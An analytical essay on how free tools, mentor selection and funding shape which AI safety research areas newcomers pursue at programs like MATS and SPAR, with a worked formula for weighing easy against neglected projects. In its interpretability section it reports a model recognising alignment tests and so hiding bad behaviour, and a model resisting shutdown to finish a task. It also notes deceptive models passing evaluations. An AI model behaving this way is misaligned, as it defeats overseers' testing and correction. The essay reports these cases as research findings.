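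These numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and each group's publications. Giving each organization a single category also causes large errors. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company does many other kinds of safety work. All 30 listed for Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, including the team that built Gemma Scope. Readers questioned the totals for both companies, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. If half of Anthropic's 40 worked on something else, interpretability would fall from 20% to 17% of technical staff, the same share as evaluations.

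Despite these errors, the comparison suggests that by 2025 neither program was consistently more concentrated on these two areas than the field around it. Interpretability made up 28% of the papers and about a fifth of technical staff. Its share at MATS was far above both figures in winter 2023–24, below both in summer 2025 and close to the share of papers in winter 2026. At SPAR, the share for mechanistic interpretability was below both in spring 2026. Evaluations accounted for 17% of technical staff, within the range of 11% to 20% in the two lists of MATS posters. The comparison can't show whether the tools shaped the mix, because researchers throughout the field use them.

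Agent foundations accounted for about 1% of papers and about 1% of technical staff. The nearest category at MATS is "agency", which is broader and had 9 posters (13%) in summer 2025 and 6 (11%) in winter 2026. The summer posters included experiments on how language models negotiate with weaker ones and on whether groups of coding agents behave less ethically than single agents, as well as mathematical work on coalitions and on how an agent should plan.

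## Whether easy tools explain the choice of projects

The claim that free tools drew newcomers toward interpretability and evaluations means that, because the tools made this work easier, more newcomers do it than would have at the same time without them. The share of projects that are about interpretability can't show by itself whether this is true, because a large share might have been just as large without TransformerLens, and a small share might have been even smaller.

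If easy tools brought more people into interpretability, those people could have come from other areas of AI safety or from outside the field. Suppose that without the tools, 30 of 100 newcomers to AI safety would choose interpretability and 70 would choose other areas. If 20 of the 70 switch because of the tools, interpretability's share rises to 50% and the other areas lose 20 people. If the tools instead attract 20 people who would never have entered AI safety, its share rises to 42% and the other areas still have 70. Some newcomers do come from outside the field. In the winter of 2023–24, 21% of MATS fellows said that without the program they would most likely have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% that they would have been taking classes.

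An experiment would give the best evidence on whether easy tools explain the choice of projects. The organizer of a hackathon with many sites could hand out starter notebooks for interpretability at a random half of the sites and equally good material on another subject at the rest, then compare what the teams chose. No program seems to have tried this. Weaker evidence for the claim would be a rise in an area's share of projects soon after a tool came out, while similar areas without new tools stayed level. It would count against the claim if the rise had begun before the tool came out, if areas without tools grew just as fast, or if fellows' subjects followed the program's choice of mentors.

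### Why easy problems might win

The best-known account of how a research field drifts toward easy problems is in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He describes two ways the drift happens.

One explanation is selection. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, join a program such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results,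 so he continues and funders keep paying him. Neither picked a problem because it was easy, but funders can see whether Bob has results much more easily than they can judge whether those results matter.

This effect can be large. Suppose 50 newcomers start in an easy area and 50 in a hard one, and after ten weeks half of the first group and a tenth of the second have results. If only those people continue, 25 remain in the easy area and 5 in the hard one. The easy area then has 83% of the people who stay, but a count of first projects would show an even split.

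Wentworth applies the same idea to companies, using a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while another's allows it on a generous reading. The company adopts the second theory, whether the executive is cynical or sincere.

Selection doesn't explain why newcomers lean toward easy problems from the start, so Wentworth adds what he calls flinching away. In his example, Carol is also working on latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the failure and make trial and error useless. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterward she justifies the switch, for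 example by reasoning that the easier version is still useful progress. As evidence, Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in a single attempt. They apparently often added a simplifying assumption and declared the level impossible without it. This suggests that the reaction is common, although the report is secondhand and solving a puzzle level is very different from pursuing a research career.

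Neither mechanism involves software, and none of the three characters works on interpretability or evaluations. Tools would plausibly strengthen both effects, since a working notebook gives Carol somewhere to start and gets Bob to a result sooner. But a problem can also lack tools because it is hard. Nobody can write a library for it until someone knows what the first experiment would be, so the same difficulty may keep away both programmers and newcomers.

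### Replies to Wentworth

Wentworth's post offers an explanation for why most of the field works on the wrong things, a premise he says he takes as given. He doesn't argue for it in the post but links to arguments elsewhere, and he says he isn't trying to persuade people who disagree. He also concedes that, under the selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization, because a problem people can make progress on deserves more effort than an equally important one they can't. The reviewer also cites a comment by the researcher Leo Gao, who points out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. AI itself advanced quickly even though most conference papers contributed nothing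 to it. Wentworth answered that he worried less about the amount of poor work than about poor work getting the most attention. Gao replied that the same had been true in AI, where many academics ignored or disliked GPT-2 and the early results on scaling.

Gao's example shows that a field can survive bad incentives, but not that alignment will. AI researchers had an advantage that alignment researchers lack, because they could see when a model worked better, whatever reviewers had thought of the paper.

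Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but doubted that researchers must confront the central problem directly. The reviewer thought people with good judgment can also do valuable work by following their curiosity.

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He thinks that student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have supplied the field with fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and that seeing a way into the hardest problems takes roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist. The first reviewer says he is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and the figures for winter 2023–24 partly support this. That winter, 28% of fellows had a doctorate or were working on one, and another 30% had a master's degree or were studying for one. Few of them would have met Wentworth's standard, though. If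 he is right about the cause, withdrawing the free tools would change little, because the same people would look for other easy problems.

He also made a partial exception for interpretability. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that most interpretability work was poor, but that the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as humanity seems to have. Quoting him against interpretability in particular therefore overstates his criticism.

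### Mentors, applicants and money

At MATS, a newcomer's subject depends heavily on decisions made before they arrive. For winter 2024–25, MATS recruited 12 advisers, who rated 87 prospective mentors. Those mentors wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to have room for 80. The mentors it accepted then chose their fellows. Fellows often picked the specific project, but in the previous winter's round the most common arrangement was for the mentor to shape the research, and some mentors assigned topics. A fellow who likes working with TransformerLens can't spend the ten weeks on it if their mentor studies chip exports.

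MATS had few governance projects in large part because it had few governance mentors. In winter 2022–23, it supported two governance researchers, both of whom declined to take fellows beyond the training phase. It approached seven people for summer 2023, and one was interested. Another attempt the following winter had little success. MATS then contacted 25 people for the next two rounds, and seven more expressed interest. It suggested that other fellowships were already using the available mentors and that some researchers might not want to be associated with Berkeley's alignment community. SPAR later offered dozens of policy projects in a single round, so the shortage may have been limited to MATS or to those years.

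Tools can still matter by reducing the time mentors spend on supervision. For 95% of mentors in winter 2023–24, supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. Mentors can probably take more fellows if those fellows can learn from tutorials and working code. Nanda's stream shows how this might work. He asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, admitted 30 people to a training phase, and took ten of them into the main program. A ten-hour trial would be much harder to set in a subject where the first experiment takes a month to build.

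In 2023, many applicants wanted to work on interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), who taught at the ML4Good bootcamps for newcomers, listed several signs of this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Of the 16 projects at the end of that June's ARENA course, 14 were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other events, and the interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the post's case against interpretability but granted that, given these numbers, junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

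These figures date from the first year or so after TransformerLens came out, so they are consistent with tools attracting people, but equally consistent with other explanations. The other hackathons included one on safety benchmarks, for which lm-eval had been available since about 2021, so interpretability's lead can't be explained simply by a lack of tools for other topics. Courses also influence what students work on. In a later review of the post, Charbel-Raphaël was pleased that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had since broadened what they taught. He admits that he schedules interpretability early in his own seminars because even a rough introduction engages students more than carefully prepared sessions on risks.

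No published survey seems to have asked newcomers why they chose their subject. MATS asked its fellows about their obstacles, their mentors and what they would otherwise have done that winter, but not about this choice. The closest substitute is Charbel-Raphaël's account of his own start. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning and asked himself, "how can I recycle that?" Interpretability was the obvious answer. He doesn't mention libraries. This is one person's memory of a choice he had come to regret, but it suggests that existing skills can lead people to a subject before they have seen its tools.

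Career incentives add pressure in the same direction. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, more than 60% of MATS fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most common answer. Fewer named it than at the start of the round, whereas the number had risen during the previous summer's round. MATS thought that the winter fellows had concentrated more on publishable projects and changed direction less. A fellow who needs a paper has good reason to choose a subject where ten weeks is enough to produce one. Fellows would need papers even without the tools, but the tools help determine which subjects can produce one in that time, so the effects of tools and career incentives are almost impossible to separate.

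Funding also has an influence partly through mentors. MATS says the number of fellows it can support depends on its funding, which depends to some extent on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors. After the main program, outside grantmakers decide which fellows can afford to continue. In winter 2023–24, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for extension grants, and 30 received them.

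Wentworth's selection should operate at this point, but MATS had some protection against it. It considered mentors' endorsements, outside funding and a written research plan. Of the plan's 100 points, 60 were for explaining which danger the project addressed and how the work would reduce it, and 40 were for the planned activities and results. Alice could have scored well with a clear account of a hard problem. It is harder to say whether she would also have got the grant, because MATS did not break the results down by subject.

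Charbel-Raphaël counted active interpretability teams at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2023. Studying a model's internals also teaches skills valued in ordinary machine learning jobs. But only 3.7% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey said they were working on making AI more capable, and that share should have been higher if newcomers had mainly wanted training for commercial work. Jobs on company safety teams are a likelier attraction. MATS mentors thought 23 of the 56 fellows they evaluated that winter could get an offer from such a team within a year.

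### What happened when tools came out

TransformerLens is the most important release for interpretability, but MATS has no figures from before it came out. The earliest usable count is from summer 2023. Interpretability's share was higher the following winter, which might be a delayed effect of the library, but most of the mentors had also changed. Among papers at the three large conferences, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, the year after TransformerLens appeared. That was also the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, which drew many researchers to language models for reasons unrelated to any library.

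Later releases don't show the expected pattern. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and nnsight's paper all came out in the second half of 2024, and interpretability's share of MATS projects was much smaller in summer 2025 than in the year before those releases. It rebounded in winter 2026, just after Gemma Scope 2 came out, but MATS must have chosen most of its mentors before then. Changes in labeling may also account for almost half of the rebound. The remaining 9 percentage points or so would have a standard error of about 8 even if each poster were an independent choice, and the real uncertainty is greater because fellows who share a mentor usually share a subject.

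Evaluations are a slightly better case, because there are figures from before and after Inspect's release in May 2024. The share of MATS projects on evaluations stayed at a fifth or less until summer 2026, two years after the release, even though Inspect was a free professional framework and MATS had announced that it wanted more evaluation projects. The higher figure for that summer is based on streams rather than projects. It seems unlikely that Inspect had a strong and immediate effect on MATS's mix of subjects. Evaluators may have switched to Inspect from their own code, which would save them time without increasing their numbers.

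Areas with few shared tools also grew. SPAR, for example, substantially expanded its policy work in 2025, which no code library can explain. Oversight and control also grew at MATS, but it is a poor comparison because many of its experiments test how models behave as agents and can use Inspect. Policy's growth shows that an area can expand without shared tools when a program recruits for it, but not how many people would have worked on interpretability without TransformerLens.

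MATS's decision to cut back on interpretability after winter 2023–24 is the most informative episode. Interpretability tools improved over the next year and a half, but the field's share at MATS still fell. The program's control over who could mentor had a stronger effect than any attraction of the tools.

Even this doesn't measure how much easy tools attract people to interpretability, because MATS decides who gets a place. If the tools had doubled the number of people eager to do interpretability, MATS could have rejected the additional applicants and its posters would have looked the same. The rejected people might have done interpretability elsewhere. The low acceptance rate for interpretability mentors in winter 2024–25 is weak evidence of such a surplus. The accepted mentors took more fellows than other mentors did, which ease of supervision could explain, but so could their seniority.

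Another weakness of all these comparisons is that tools attract people to an area, but people also build tools for areas they already work in. Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he was already doing interpretability, and Google made Gemma Scope for a community that was already training autoencoders. When an area becomes popular for any reason, more programmers will soon write libraries for it, so the number of tools would rise with popularity even if the tools attracted nobody.

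On this evidence, tools probably have a moderate effect on what newcomers ask to do and a larger effect on what they can finish. In selective programs, tools appear to affect the mix of subjects much less than the choice of mentors does. They may matter most where nobody assigns a mentor, as in hackathons and independent projects, but the evidence there is mainly a few figures from 2023.

### The influence of a large program

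When MATS explained how it chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it said that supporting too many people with one style of research might unintentionally steer the composition of AI safety research. It had about 60 fellows at the time, equal to 12% of the roughly 500 technical researchers in the field. The number of places for summer 2026 equals about a fifth of the technical staff estimated for 2025. Fellows are temporary and some don't stay in the field, so these ratios overstate MATS's influence in any one year. But MATS runs more than one round a year, and the fellows who stay go on to hire and mentor others.

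Besides the quality of each proposal, MATS therefore considered what the mentor would do without its support, whether the agenda might open up a new direction, and how the mentor and fellows would affect the wider field. It saw less reason to support mentors whose subjects already had a good supply of students from universities. In winter 2024–25 it generally accepted mentors whom its advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, then gave some places to people rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It did this partly to offset biases it suspected in its panel of advisers. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the ratings of advisers who specialized in them.

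The procedure lets a program quickly turn down surplus interpretability mentors, but the program can't admit people who haven't applied. MATS took about two years to find a handful of governance mentors.

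## Weighing easy projects against neglected problems

Suppose an organizer has thirty places on a ten-week fellowship. Applicants who want to work on interpretability or evaluations can run their first experiment within days. Problems such as agent foundations, scalable oversight, governance and security might get fewer places, and they differ in how much a newcomer can finish in ten weeks.

### What a newcomer could finish in ten weeks

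In agent foundations, a newcomer with strong mathematics could take an existing formal model of an agent that decides whether to let people switch it off, weaken one assumption, and prove that the result still holds or find a counterexample. Others can check the proof, but there is no agreed way to check whether the model captures what matters about real AI systems. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026), a rough ranking by someone moving into the field, rates the quality of feedback at one out of five in agent foundations and five in interpretability. Supervisors are also scarce. Thirty fellows would be almost four times the number of staff that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in this category.

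Scalable oversight is easier to start on. A team could have a weak model judge debates between two copies of a stronger one, on questions with known answers, and measure whether the debates make the judge more accurate. Inspect can run this. But scalable oversight is meant to help people with questions whose answers they can't check, and this experiment depends on someone already knowing the answers. Human judges would make it more realistic but would take more money and time. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda worried that few people seemed excited about this kind of work. MATS has a large combined track for oversight and control, so an organizer would need to know how much of it is oversight before calling the subject neglected.

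*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Richard Ngo's estimate that someone with no background could, within six months, write a post or paper that advances knowledge of a governance topic. Ten weeks is less than half of that. People with relevant expertise need less time. A lawyer, for example, could compare how two AI laws define a serious incident and list the cases that one covers and the other misses. Newcomers usually lack contact with the people who would use their findings. An official drafting a rule can quickly explain which question matters, and a good mentor knows such officials.

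Security researchers try to stop thieves and hostile states from stealing a model's weights or tampering with the machines it runs on. Some work on side-channel analysis, which looks for secrets that leak through indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. Someone who knows computer security could reproduce a known leak on a test machine and measure how much a proposed defense reduces it. Testing the defense in a large data center is much harder and requires the owner's permission. A newcomer without a security background would probably spend most of the ten weeks learning. The field growth analysis lists 21 people at organizations in its AI security category, about a sixth of the number for interpretability.

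### A worked comparison

An organizer can compare projects by multiplying three rough judgments:

value = importance × chance of an informative result × chance that nobody else would have found it.

Importance is how much the answer would help reduce the risks from AI, on a scale where the easy project scores 1. A negative result counts as informative if it is convincing enough to save others the attempt. All the numbers in this comparison are invented.

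Suppose an easy project has an importance of 1, a 60% chance of an informative result, and a 30% chance that nobody else would have found that result. It scores 1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A hard project is five times as important, and few others are trying it, so the chance that nobody else would have found the result is 80%. If its chance of an informative result is p, it scores 5 × p × 0.8 = 4p. The two scores are equal when p = 0.18 / 4 = 0.045, so the hard project is the better choice if its chance of an informative result is above 4.5%.

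That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Easy project | Hard project | Chance at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.18 | 4p | 4.5% |
| Twice as many other teams on the easy question | 0.06 | 4p | 1.5% |
| Hard question as crowded as the easy one | 0.18 | 1.5p | 12% |
| Easy project teaches more | 0.38 | 4p + 0.1 | 7% |
| Results must be usable within three years | 0.144 | 0.8p | 18% |

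The second and third rows show the effect of crowding. If each other team has a one in five chance of answering the question, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.3 with five other teams (0.8^5) and about 0.1 with ten. Doubling the number of other teams therefore removes two thirds of the easy project's value. A hard question loses value in the same way if an organizer sends a whole cohort to work on it.

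The fourth row adds training value, 0.2 for the easy project and 0.1 for the hard one, because quick experiments show beginners their mistakes sooner. In the discussion under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an ARENA organizer defended the course's many interpretability projects by saying that they were mainly meant to teach engineering and group work, and that nobody expected them to be important research. Mentoring can lead to careers. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda had mentored about 50 people by 2025, and seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. But the training argument is much weaker for someone's fifth easy project than for their first.

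A short deadline can favor either project. In the last row, very capable AI arrives in three years and later results are useless. An easy result has an 80% chance of being usable by then and a hard one 20%, so the hard project needs an 18% chance of success. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecaster expects AI to speed up most research on new capabilities tenfold before it does the same for safety research. That would leave safety researchers even less time, although the forecaster spent only about a week on the question and calls the model highly uncertain.

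Automation could also make easy projects less valuable, since an AI system might soon produce the same result. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* ranks scalable oversight and interpretability first and agent foundations last. If automation reduced the easy project's last term from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would fall from 4.5% to 1.5%. One commenter expects AI to take over all these fields at about the same time, once it can do open-ended research. The last term would then shrink in the same proportion for both projects, and the threshold would stay at 4.5%.

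The formula doesn't determine how important a problem is, which is what people disagree about most. If the hard problem is only twice as important as the easy one, the threshold rises from 4.5% to 11%. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance of success from a 10% chance, either. The calculation is most useful for identifying the assumption behind a disagreement.

The formula also shows why hard projects are difficult to defend afterward. Thirty easy projects would produce 18 informative results on average, while thirty hard ones at the 4.5% threshold would produce one or two, with a one in four chance of none. A funder who counts results after one round will prefer the easy projects even though the formula values both groups equally. This is the selection effect that Wentworth described. An organizer who wants fellows to take on hard problems should agree with funders in advance to judge the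 fellows on how well they chose and tested their ideas.

### How important interpretability is

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the ML4Good teacher who wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that people judge interpretability by a lower standard than other research. In 2023, researchers found attacks that worked against leading chat models without examining the models' internals, and he suspects the result would have caused far more excitement if it had come from interpretability. He also expected models to write out their plans in English, which is much easier to monitor than activations. He argues that even complete understanding wouldn't remove the danger, just as understanding atomic bombs hasn't made them safe. He still wants some people to do interpretability, but thinks most of the effort would reduce risk more elsewhere, especially in governance.

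Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that mechanistic interpretability can achieve its goal. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. A short explanation would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. He also thinks the field's record is poor. In a 2023 study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and those parts explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

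Hendrycks would reduce funding for mechanistic interpretability and look instead for patterns across many activations at once, an approach called representation engineering. He helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. An organizer who agrees with him should offer different projects but can keep teaching the same tools, because representation engineering also requires open weights and hooks.

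Ngo replied to Charbel-Raphaël that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability is the best route to a principled understanding of how neural networks work. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described his team's work as a bet on creating new abilities that later safety techniques could use. These replies justify having some people work on interpretability, but they don't show how many are needed. Charbel-Raphaël later wrote that some of his claims were out of date and that interpretability had become more promising, partly because of sparse autoencoders, but he stood by his view of the field's priorities. Sparse autoencoders have since had mixed results in practice.

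Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing, but he told Wiblin that researchers probably won't fully reverse-engineer advanced models in time. He now sees a "high chance of medium big deal" instead of a small chance of an enormous one. He also thinks interpretability attracts too many people compared with other safety research, partly because its puzzles are appealing and its teaching materials are good. This is only his impression, but it supports the idea that easy entry affects what people choose to work on. He would send newcomers with no strong preference to a less crowded area.

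But he warns against treating researchers as interchangeable, and thinks he himself would be much less effective in another field. In the formula, a researcher's fit with the field affects the chance of an informative result. If moving a talented interpretability researcher to agent foundations lowers that chance from 60% to 1%, the move loses value even though the new problem is five times as important.

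His team explained its change of direction in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends that researchers start from a safety problem, choose a proxy task (a test on today's models that shows whether they are making progress on the problem), and try the simplest methods first. The team aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks, after which researchers look for a proxy task or move on.

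One of its examples comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers then computed a direction for this recognition from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Their partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

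Some of this work doesn't need activations. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down while it was solving mathematics problems. They read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its task. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, it stopped resisting. Nanda says anyone could do this kind of research on an open-weight reasoning model. He no longer thinks it is very productive to study the small algorithmic tasks that were popular a few years ago.

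Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal of fully understanding models. He compares a fix that nobody understands to changing a program's settings at random until it works, with no way to know when it will fail again. He also argues that full understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. As evidence of progress, he describes small models that his team trained to have few connections. About six attention channels and neurons in these models explain a behavior roughly as complex as the indirect-object task. The circuit for that task in GPT-2 small had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. But this compares different models, and the new ones were designed to be easier to understand.

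One commenter replied that no person could hold all the details of an advanced model in mind, but still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if a method has to beat simpler ones on a task, as in the pragmatic approach, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps them understand anything.

The pragmatic approach is usually better for a ten-week team, because the team can find out early whether a simple method already solves the problem. Crowding is also less of a concern. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that only 30 to 60 people were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability, and a question about a newly released model may have no other team working on it. An organizer can therefore ask for less work on familiar circuits while still accepting some people who want to study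 a model's internals.

### Whether evaluations reduce risk

An evaluation doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it reduces risk when someone makes a better decision because of the result. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda criticized safety research that has no path to making systems do what people want, but made an exception for evaluations because they help in a different way.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht writes that developers can use evaluation results to decide whether and how to release a model, and governments can use them to set stricter rules for more dangerous models. Without reliable tests, governments have to rely on cruder measures, which make their rules less precise. Leicht also warns that people may misread the results, or get used to bad ones and fail to act.

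An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, makes a stronger criticism in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*. Evaluators assume that somebody will stop a dangerous model, but the adviser knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to do anything. The adviser also thinks evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Companies should have to show that their work won't cause a catastrophe, but currently they can continue until someone else shows that a model is dangerous. Talented people who could be campaigning for laws spend their time on tests instead.

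One commenter replied that relevant laws do exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The commenter also said, without giving evidence, that evaluators' work had often helped get such laws passed. Another commenter argued that legislators can require testing more easily if capable testers already exist.

The adviser's third complaint is that evaluators depend on companies for early access to the models they test, which discourages public criticism. This matters less for a small team that uses a released model through the ordinary paid interface, because it has no special access to lose. But such a team can't influence the decision to release the model.

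Even a well-run test may not settle an argument. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 200 conversations. That result will reassure someone who thinks deception is unlikely, but someone who expects a deceptive model to behave well during tests will learn very little. *The limits of black box evaluations* uses this reasoning to argue that major disagreements will persist without better theory. If so, some work on agent foundations would make evaluations more useful, even though the two areas compete for the same fellows.

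In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo recommends measuring abilities on a scale instead of with a single pass mark, because a pass mark is informative only around the time models reach it. He also prefers testing abilities that already worry many people, such as hacking and deception. Organizers choosing which evaluations to support can ask applicants who would act differently after a high score than after a low one. A team that can name a company's safety staff, a regulator or a group of researchers has a better case than one that only says that no such test exists.

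### What programs have done to widen their mix

MATS uses outside advisers and planned shares for each area to rebalance its research. In autumn 2026, it also added two tracks, one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations or build up the field, and began running three fellowships a year instead of two. The autumn round ended on 4 December, so it is too early to know what those fellows achieved. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists who offered to supervise for winter 2027, and some mentors appear in more than one track.

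| Winter 2027 track | Mentors or teams listed | Also listed under empirical research |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 34 | — |
| Policy and governance | 11 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 |
| Founding and field-building | 6 | 1 |
| Systems security | 4 | 1 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 | 0 |

Recruitment in governance has clearly improved since the program's early rounds, with 11 mentors or teams now listed. But the new range of tracks is somewhat narrower than it looks, because seven of the nine biosecurity entries and four of the six theory entries also appear under empirical research. Only the Alignment Research Center and Ngo appear under theory alone. The list doesn't show how many fellows each mentor will take, so readers can't tell from it how the places will be divided.

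The field-building track could ease the shortage of supervisors. If a fellow starts an organization that trains people in security or theory, later programs will have more mentors. This could take years, and most new organizations would at first compete for the same few experts.

Shared tools can make other areas easier to enter. For example, ControlArena and LinuxArena give researchers ready-made environments for AI control experiments. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* describes these environments as a good foundation for more complicated ones. Scalable oversight could similarly use standard sets of questions and judges. In governance, the equivalent of a starter notebook might be a list of questions that officials want answered, along with the relevant laws and a good sample memo. These resources would save each new fellow a few weeks, though the work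 would still require judgment.

Teaching can change what newcomers want to work on before they apply. The person who ranked the fields by ease of automation says an ML4Good bootcamp increased their interest in technical governance, evaluations and field-building. Ngo thought many people chose interpretability because no alternative looked as promising to them, and that the best remedy was to explain clearly why other directions are worth pursuing. An organizer can do this with little effort by asking a researcher from each neglected area to present one problem and a realistic first step.

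With thirty places, a cautious organizer might reserve ten for neglected problems that a mentor can supervise, spread over several questions so that no single one becomes crowded. Fellows on those projects could aim for a small result by the third week, such as a counterexample or a comment from an official, so that they have time to change direction. The other twenty places could go to interpretability and evaluation projects with a clear test or a likely user. The right split depends on the mentors available and on success rates by area, which nobody has published. MATS and Apart report how many fellows publish, but they combine all subjects. If they recorded each project's area, original question and outcome two years later, organizers could replace the invented 60% and 4.5% with real figures.
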